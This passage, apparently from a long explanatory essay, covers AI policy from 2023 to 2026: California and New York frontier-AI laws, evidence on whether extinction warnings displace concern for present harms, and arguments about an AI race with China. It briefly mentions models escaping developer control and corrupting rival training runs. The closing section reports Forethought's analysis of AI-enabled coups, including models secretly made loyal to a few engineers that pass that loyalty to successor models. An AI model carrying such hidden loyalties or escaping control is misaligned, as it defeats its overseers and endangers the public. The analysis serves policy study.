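Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and a year after the veto he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

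| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | yes | yes, published | yes, published |
| Ability to shut the model down | yes | no | no |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | no |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
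| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | vetoed | in force since January 2026 | takes effect in January 2027 |

The California and New York laws both keep SB 1047's focus on catastrophic risk. California's law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it covers include a model escaping its developer's control. The attorney general enforces the law, and the state's emergency office receives incident reports. New York's law adds an office within the state's financial regulator.

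One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had predicted that large companies would support rules that merely made their existing practices compulsory. SB 53 fits that description quite well, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety policies, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Even so, the law makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon its policy when competition gets tougher, and it protects employees who report a catastrophic danger.

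Neither state requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, a requirement Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023. Parts of the industry still considered the rules too strict. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A few months later, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

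## Whether extinction warnings displace concern for present harms, 2023–2026

California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it aim to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. AI was already hurting people in less dramatic ways. An algorithm used by many American hospitals had underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and police had arrested people after face-recognition software wrongly matched their photographs. From 2023, some researchers and campaigners argued that warnings of extinction drew attention and money away from such harms, a claim that, unlike most objections to longtermism, can be tested.

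### The distraction claim

On 31 March 2023, nine days after the open letter calling for a pause, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. They had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a much-cited paper on the costs of large language models. They warned against being distracted by an imagined AI utopia or apocalypse while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

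The journal *Nature* made a similar argument that June in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) criticises the editorial at length and reports that the editors called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The claim about regulation has held up poorly, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk.

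CEPS mentioned distraction only in passing in January 2024 and concentrated on discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. It objected that longtermists in effect use a discount rate of zero. At 3 per cent a year, a life in a thousand years' time counts for about one seven-trillionth of a life today. But a life in twenty years' time still counts for 55 per cent of one, so discounting does little to reduce the weight of a catastrophe that might kill people who are already alive. The objection therefore weakens Bostrom's calculations much more than Shulman and Thornley's.

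AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, published the fullest version of the claim. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that long-term risks matter and that work on present and future dangers could in theory be complementary. They think the two conflict once somebody relies on expected-value calculations like Bostrom's, because no present harm can then outweigh the long-term risks. They also argue that such calculations tend to miss a route to disaster in which human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with a threat to its survival. They concede that it would take empirical research to show how common this omission is.

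Their argument explains why a strict longtermist might neglect present harms, but it does not establish whether voters, journalists, scientists and officials actually do. The word "distraction" is also used for at least four different claims about these groups.

| Extinction warnings reduce... | A convincing test would compare... |
|---|---|
| public concern about present harms | people who have heard the warnings with similar people who have not |
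| media attention to present harms | coverage after a burst of extinction stories with the coverage there would otherwise have been |
| research on present harms | the projects and careers that researchers chose with those they would have chosen |
| laws and budgets for present harms | what officials and donors did with what they would have done |

A fall in the share of coverage about present harms does not prove that extinction warnings displaced concern for them. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI in a month, 50 of them about present harms. Extinction warnings then become news, and the total doubles to 200, with 80 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, even though newspapers printed 30 more of these stories. The warnings displaced coverage of present harms only if newspapers would have printed more than 80 such stories without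 them.

### A low bar for large disasters

Price, a former academic director of the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, objected to *Nature*'s editorial on different grounds, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient. Criminal courts require strong evidence to convict because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. By this reasoning, dismissing a warning of extinction requires far stronger evidence than investigating it, and Price doubted that the editors had such evidence.

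The main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real rate at around 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk humanity should accept.

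One objection is that this principle lets anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that a practical response has to rely on experts. That seems to justify investigating, although the experts disagree.

The principle doesn't settle how to divide a fixed budget between preventing extinction and, say, fixing biased hiring software. That depends on how much good the next dollar would do in each area, which can be very little even when the danger is huge. Price favours working on both. The courtroom example also implies that the bar for coercing people because of a danger should stay high even when the bar for studying it is low.

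### What people worry about

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

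Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
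|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and most estimates for immediate harms also rose. People in the third study thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they saw.

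The exception is Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, as the distraction claim predicts. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051). The correction was reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. The larger third study also did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. But participants in Study 2 rated a single statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, which may have affected the answers.

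These experiments measured opinions just after participants read five headlines, so they could not show the effect of three years of such headlines. Ratings also let a person score both dangers ten out of ten, whereas a voter writing to a senator has to pick a subject. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition, which comes closer to a forced choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A LessWrong essay, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cited the same study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but three short experiments cannot establish that.

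Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with things close to home, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If so, these warnings compete only weakly with present harms for the public's attention. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people who fear extinction long suspected the opposite problem, that everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation.

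### Searches and headlines

Nobody has run a comparable test on the media. The closest is a late-2023 analysis of Google searches by a writer who works in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Interest in existential risk rose sharply that spring, after the release of GPT-4 and the open letter. The analyst asked whether this reduced interest in present harms and in the people and organisations campaigning against them.

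Extinction warnings mostly did not displace interest in present harms. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were all higher after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and spring 2023, and critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. But interest in AI was growing generally, so the analyst also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI as a whole. For ten of the 14 topics, the model showed no clear effect. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose with interest in extinction. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction, and searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1. The analyst flagged only copyright as a possible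 exception, although the margin of error for AI ethics also excluded zero.

All these estimates depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is very unlikely. A Senate hearing or a famous scientist's resignation can lead people to look up both extinction and copyright in the same week, making interest in one appear to cause interest in the other. A big lawsuit in a quiet week for extinction would make interest in one appear to reduce interest in the other. The analyst accepted that the model was wrong and called the evidence weak. Searches are also a poor substitute for news coverage, since they show what readers looked for and not what editors cut. The data fit badly with a collapse of interest in present harms in 2023, but that interest may still have grown more slowly than it would have without the warnings.

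### Two research fields

AI safety and AI ethics have become fairly separate fields, with safety researchers working on how to control powerful systems and ethics researchers on fairness and accountability. To measure the gap, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then linked researchers who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 with at least two papers.

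Their main measure is homophily, the share of these links that join two people from the same field:

homophily = (safety–safety links + ethics–ethics links) ÷ all links.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The two fields were also less connected through shared co-authors than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

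These figures probably overstate the gap. Because Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers, writing a paper together makes two people look more alike. By their definitions, someone who has written only safety papers cannot have a co-author who has written only ethics papers. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so the comparison with chance exaggerates the separation. Also, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9 per cent, so most of that concentration has little to do with the divide.

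Evidence that extinction warnings displaced concern for present harms would be students who chose safety over ethics because of the warnings, or grants that moved from ethics to safety. Roytburg and Miller did not look for either. Even a wide gap between the two fields would not show displacement. Heart and cancer specialists also write papers mostly with their own colleagues, and that doesn't mean heart research has taken money from cancer research. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone. These similar totals do not suggest that one field is crowding out the other, although two conferences devoted to ethics raise the ethics total somewhat. The safety category also includes topics such as keeping a model reliable on unfamiliar data, which many people study without thinking about extinction.

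### Budgets

Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. That funding took money from work on present harms only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded such work, and a funder that chose AI because of existential risk might well have spent the money on pandemics instead.

Grants to organisations working on present harms rose in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the yearly amount rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These few cases from a single year make an immediate collapse in funding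 implausible, but foundations often take months to change course, so a slower decline remains possible.

### Laws

As evidence of influence on lawmaking, Loi and colleagues cite a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich helped lead the Senate's nine forums on AI in 2023, only one of which was about doomsday scenarios. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. President Biden's executive order that autumn had a similar mix. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* notes that the order dealt with AI's harms in housing, work and education as well as with frontier models. But the essay warns that putting everything under the heading of "safety" steers governments towards standards and reporting rules and away from addressing surveillance and workers' lack of power. That would displace remedies even if every harm stayed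 on the agenda.

The Bletchley summit fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The British organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. In March 2024 a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, asking that emerging concerns not overshadow known harms, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). The coalition feared displacement, but its letter does not show that any had occurred.

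In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) tried to connect competing stories about AI with policy. They compared three texts: an extinction warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (co-founded by Yudkowsky), Andreessen's manifesto for faster development, and DAIR's research philosophy. In their reading, each presents the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy, whether that is a global off switch, free markets or control by affected communities. They also find traces of such thinking in official policy, such as Biden's compute threshold, which treats more computation as more dangerous. They say this sidelines harms to workers and the economy.

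One text per camp is weak evidence for Oldenburg and Papyshev's claim, and the rest of Biden's order counts against their reading of it. They also credit the critics of present harms with shaping the EU's AI Act, so at least one large jurisdiction passed the kind of law that extinction warnings are said to prevent. They say they do not know how any of these stories reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Without such interviews, their study can show that a story resembles a law, but not that one story displaced another.

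Present harms did lose ground in Washington later. The Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 covers child protection, copyright and jobs, and asks Congress to override state laws. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, points out that it omits algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental damage and most of data privacy. Smith blames an ideology that treats AI as neutral and regulation as interference. David Sacks, one of the framework's main architects, had called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Smith's explanation is more convincing than the claim that extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, because the same administration had been just as dismissive of catastrophic risk and had revoked Biden's order, which addressed both.

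By mid-2026, only the frontier half had begun to return. In May, advisers who had worked on AI under presidents of different parties agreed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026) that it posed immediate national security risks. Lawfare suggested that the old quarrel between "doomers" and accelerationists over government testing of models was ending. In June, Trump asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. In an NPR interview, KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026), Alondra Nelson, who ran Biden's science office, called this a "sea change" and attributed it to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. She regretted that the public would not see even an outline of the test results.

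The new agreement covered cyberattacks and weapons, not extinction. But people who feared extinction had spent three years telling officials to test frontier models for cyber and weapons dangers, so they may have helped decide which half of Biden's order came back. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes the stronger accusation that speculation about existential risk, together with talk of an arms race, is helping to justify the military's hurried use of unreliable AI. If so, the warnings would be adding to present harms as well as competing with them for attention. No published study has tested either idea.

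## The race with China as a reason for control, 2024–2025

Talk of an arms race with China became central to arguments about AI in 2024. The best-known warnings of 2023 had been that humanity could lose control of AI, while the new one was that the United States could lose a race to build it. The case for giving one body power in response to the danger barely changed. It held that defeat would be permanent, that only winning could prevent it, and that only this body could win, so it needed power now.

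### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose economic model of safety spending Thorstad had criticised, worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027 and that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He had roots in effective altruism, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out, but in the essay he wrote about national defence.

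In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but its equipment was 20 to 30 years behind. The American-led coalition lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. He argues that if AI did the research, decades of military progress might take a few years, so a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, perhaps even against nuclear weapons. He thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster and stealing American methods. He also argues that a dictator with robot police would never have to fear a mutiny and might rule forever. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include such a dictatorship, so Aschenbrenner departs from earlier arguments more in the cause he expects than in the kind of disaster he fears.

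In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner cited the risk of losing control of AI as another reason to be ahead of China. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its systems safer, while a country with a two-month lead could not. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

His remedy, in the chapter *IV. The Project*, was a state-led programme. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no private company could keep Chinese spies out, that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that OpenAI's board had shown in 2023 how weak a company's own safeguards were. He preferred to trust courts, Congress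 and generals who refuse illegal orders. But in a footnote he observes that a chief executive plotting a coup would not need the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. By the same reasoning, a president whose soldiers were machines could act without the generals' help.

Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly predicting a state project, not recommending one. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such predictions help bring about the world they describe, because presenting AI as a threat to the nation rather than humanity leads governments to turn to military force. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about spending, capability and military importance but denies that a government takeover follows from them.

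So far the sceptics have been right about the politics. A US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI in November 2024, and a year later President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science, to the Manhattan Project. But the companies kept control of their laboratories. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were on track by May 2026, but there had been no merger and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. This judgment may change, because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 and the government did take power over the release of models in 2026.

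### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, agreed that superintelligence could decide the balance of power but thought a Manhattan Project to build it would be a mistake. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that China would notice such a project and try to stop it before it succeeded, because the Americans might lose control of their AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and have China at their mercy.

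*Superintelligence Strategy* described a stand-off in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. It named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then attack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb its datacentres. The paper argued that major powers were already close to this position, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on which responses to expect and building datacentres away from cities.

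They added a nonproliferation policy aimed at terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, companies would guard their models against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The third part of the strategy was to compete, above all by making more chips in the United States, since most advanced ones come from Taiwan. Under this plan, each great power would hold an informal veto over the others' most ambitious projects, backed by the threat of sabotage, and there would be no new world authority.

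Nuclear deterrence works because a missile attack is easy to detect. States threatening sabotage would have to respond to progress inside a datacentre, which is much harder to see, and a state that acted on a false alarm could start the war it wanted to avoid. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in April 2025 that the scheme needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anybody plans for it. That is a good argument for hotlines and agreed limits, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would prevent war.

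### Washington chooses dominance

The White House adopted the argument that America must race China but mostly dropped the warnings about losing control of AI. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Three days later Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD describes the order as a turn away from managing risk. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

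Companies changed what they asked of government. OpenAI cited China when it asked the White House in March for relief from state laws. In May Altman told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership, two years after he had suggested licensing to the Senate. Fear of China was therefore used to argue both for removing controls on companies and for the state taking companies over.

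The race with China also became a reason to move power over AI from the states to the federal government. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Those who wanted America to stay ahead of China disagreed about whether to sell it chips. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, called for tighter enforcement of export controls. That summer the administration let Nvidia resume selling one of its weaker AI chips to China, and in December it approved sales of a much stronger one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the plan's support for datacentres and safety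 testing, but called for strict export controls to protect America's lead.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech published on 13 October 2025, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark contrasted AI with the shapes a child sees in a dark bedroom, which turn out to be clothes on a chair when the light is on. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid of it. He wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, watch for harm to users' mental health and publish what they know about misaligned systems, but he did not ask for licensing.

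Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman publicly took Anthropic's side (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

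Dario Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from California's SB 53, and that it had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed to a $200 million defence contract and said the real danger to American leadership was selling China the chips it could not make itself.

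Sacks was right that Anthropic had influenced the law, since Amodei says it did. The rest of his charge fits SB 53 badly, because the law exempts every small company and so is a poor barrier to entry. Clark's speech supports Sacks's suspicion a little more, since Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But Clark said this openly, while urging companies to listen to unions and religious leaders.

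Stigler's theory fits chip controls better than it fits SB 53. Chinese developers sell cheap models that compete with Anthropic's, and limits on their chips would hold them back. That December, Anthropic's head of national security titled his Senate testimony *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). But Anthropic has given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, and chip controls may be wise even if it profits from them. Sacks had financial interests too. The New York Times reported in November that he still held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest.

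### The race in numbers

All these proposals assume that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption with a model of two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing for maximum safety. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence until people can do it safely.

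The model has four parameters. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in chips, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing does no harm, to 1, when the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and it can be much larger than 1. σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher σ is, the less being ahead or cutting corners improves the odds of winning.

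A state's expected payoff is

*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*],

where *s* is its own chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins and *s*′ is its rival's. Roussel and colleagues set this chance at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The 15 per cent risk is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The formula gives the payoffs below for two equally capable states when *C* is 1 and σ is 0.1. With these settings, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

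| Choices | Payoff if *W* = 0.7 | Payoff if *W* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A state races while its rival pauses | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A state pauses while its rival races | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Both states race | 0.40 | 0.28 |

When *W* is 0.7, a state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Trust, because an agreement can hold if each side believes the other. When *W* is 1, the outcome is Preemption. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 0.28 each, although they could have had 0.50.

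The two columns assume the same technology and differ only in how much each state thinks it would lose by coming second. For equal states, an agreement to pause can hold only if *C* is at least 0.81 when *W* is 0.7, and at least 1.59 when *W* is 1. Doubling σ lowers the second minimum to 0.76, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. An official who calls superintelligence a decisive weapon and says it is nearly here pushes both parameters toward a race. A columnist in The New Indian Express makes this point about Trump's remark, "Whoever wins AI, wins." AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to gain a lasting, decisive lead, which would put *W* below 1.

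In Safe Harmony, both states see catastrophe as so harmful that each pauses even if the other races. For equal states, this requires *C* to be about 5.9 when *W* is 0.7 and about 8.9 when *W* is 1.

The remaining outcome, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, requires a clear leader. Suppose that *W* and *C* are both 1 and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader does slightly better by pausing. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing against a leader who has paused, so it races. It would agree to pause only if it put *C* at about 3.7 or more, compared with 1.59 if the two states were evenly matched. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted a large American lead partly so that the United States could slow down. In the model, a lead makes the leader more willing to pause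 but the follower less willing.

The model may make a pause look more attractive than it would be in practice. It assumes that when both states pause, each keeps its full chance of winning and loses nothing from the delay. It also has only two players and one decision, so neither player can cheat partway through. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds time to the model and finds that the period in which an agreement can hold ends sooner when the two countries are more alike.

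Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high. They cite Biden's order and the founding of the American AI Safety Institute, but don't mention that Trump revoked the order or that the institute dropped "safety" from its name. American policy in 2025 is better evidence of a rising *W* than of a rising *C*.

### How a race could defeat its purpose

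Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises used to justify a race but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let one state disarm the others, as Aschenbrenner believes, rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is ready. Perfect secrecy might prevent that, but even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If spies get in, rivals keep pace and the lead disappears. Concentrating the project at one guarded site also makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

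A state that avoided war would then have to keep control of its AI. An advance sudden enough to overwhelm every other military would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory in the race could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

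Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Trust outcome above, and illustrate it with a table of payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs appear to be reversed, since a state that cooperates while its rival races gets 2 and the rival gets 0. That would make cooperating the best choice whatever the rival does. With those two numbers swapped, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections would not need to be close to perfect.

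That figure depends on the choice of payoffs. In the KU Leuven model with *W* at 0.7 and *C* at 1, a state needs to be about 85 per cent sure that its rival will pause. If *C* is 3, it needs to be only about 23 per cent sure. Two governments that both prefer an agreement can therefore still need very good inspections, unless they are very afraid of losing control.

Aschenbrenner argues that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. Katzke and Futerman answer that a project of this size needs enormous datacentres visible to satellites, though they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change that. Their argument also does not apply to ordinary competition. A government that wants better AI than China's for its economy and army, but does not expect a decisive weapon, can pursue it without falling into the trap.

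### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity, whose effects took decades because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well. They argue that AI methods can advance very quickly in the laboratory while product development and adoption by people and institutions stay slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a few months' lead in building models is worth much less than Aschenbrenner claims.

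Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation could make the world less safe. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so keeping it from others requires ever more intrusive controls. If a few licensed companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects all the products built on it, and those companies become very powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect the targets of attacks, which does not require anyone to decide who may own a powerful model. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and software companies can use AI to find their own weaknesses before criminals do.

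This works better against fraud than against a new virus, because defences against a virus take much longer to prepare. Slow adoption is also less reassuring when an AI company uses its own models to build better ones, because it can adopt them without anyone else's permission. A defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* can add that advanced chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that few factories can make. Limits on chips might not last, but a delay of a few years would give hospitals and power companies time to prepare.

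### One project and the risk of a coup

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied what might happen inside the country that wins the race. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that anyone who seizes power needs help. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

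Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could be used in a coup. A head of state might order military systems that obey only him. A few engineers might hide a loyalty to themselves in a model, which could pass it on when helping to build its successors. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for the planning and hacking needed to seize power. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems.

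Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024) tentatively opposes merging the leading laboratories into a single project, mainly because that project would have no domestic rival able to expose or resist it. The paper finds the effects of a merger on security and on the race with China less clear.

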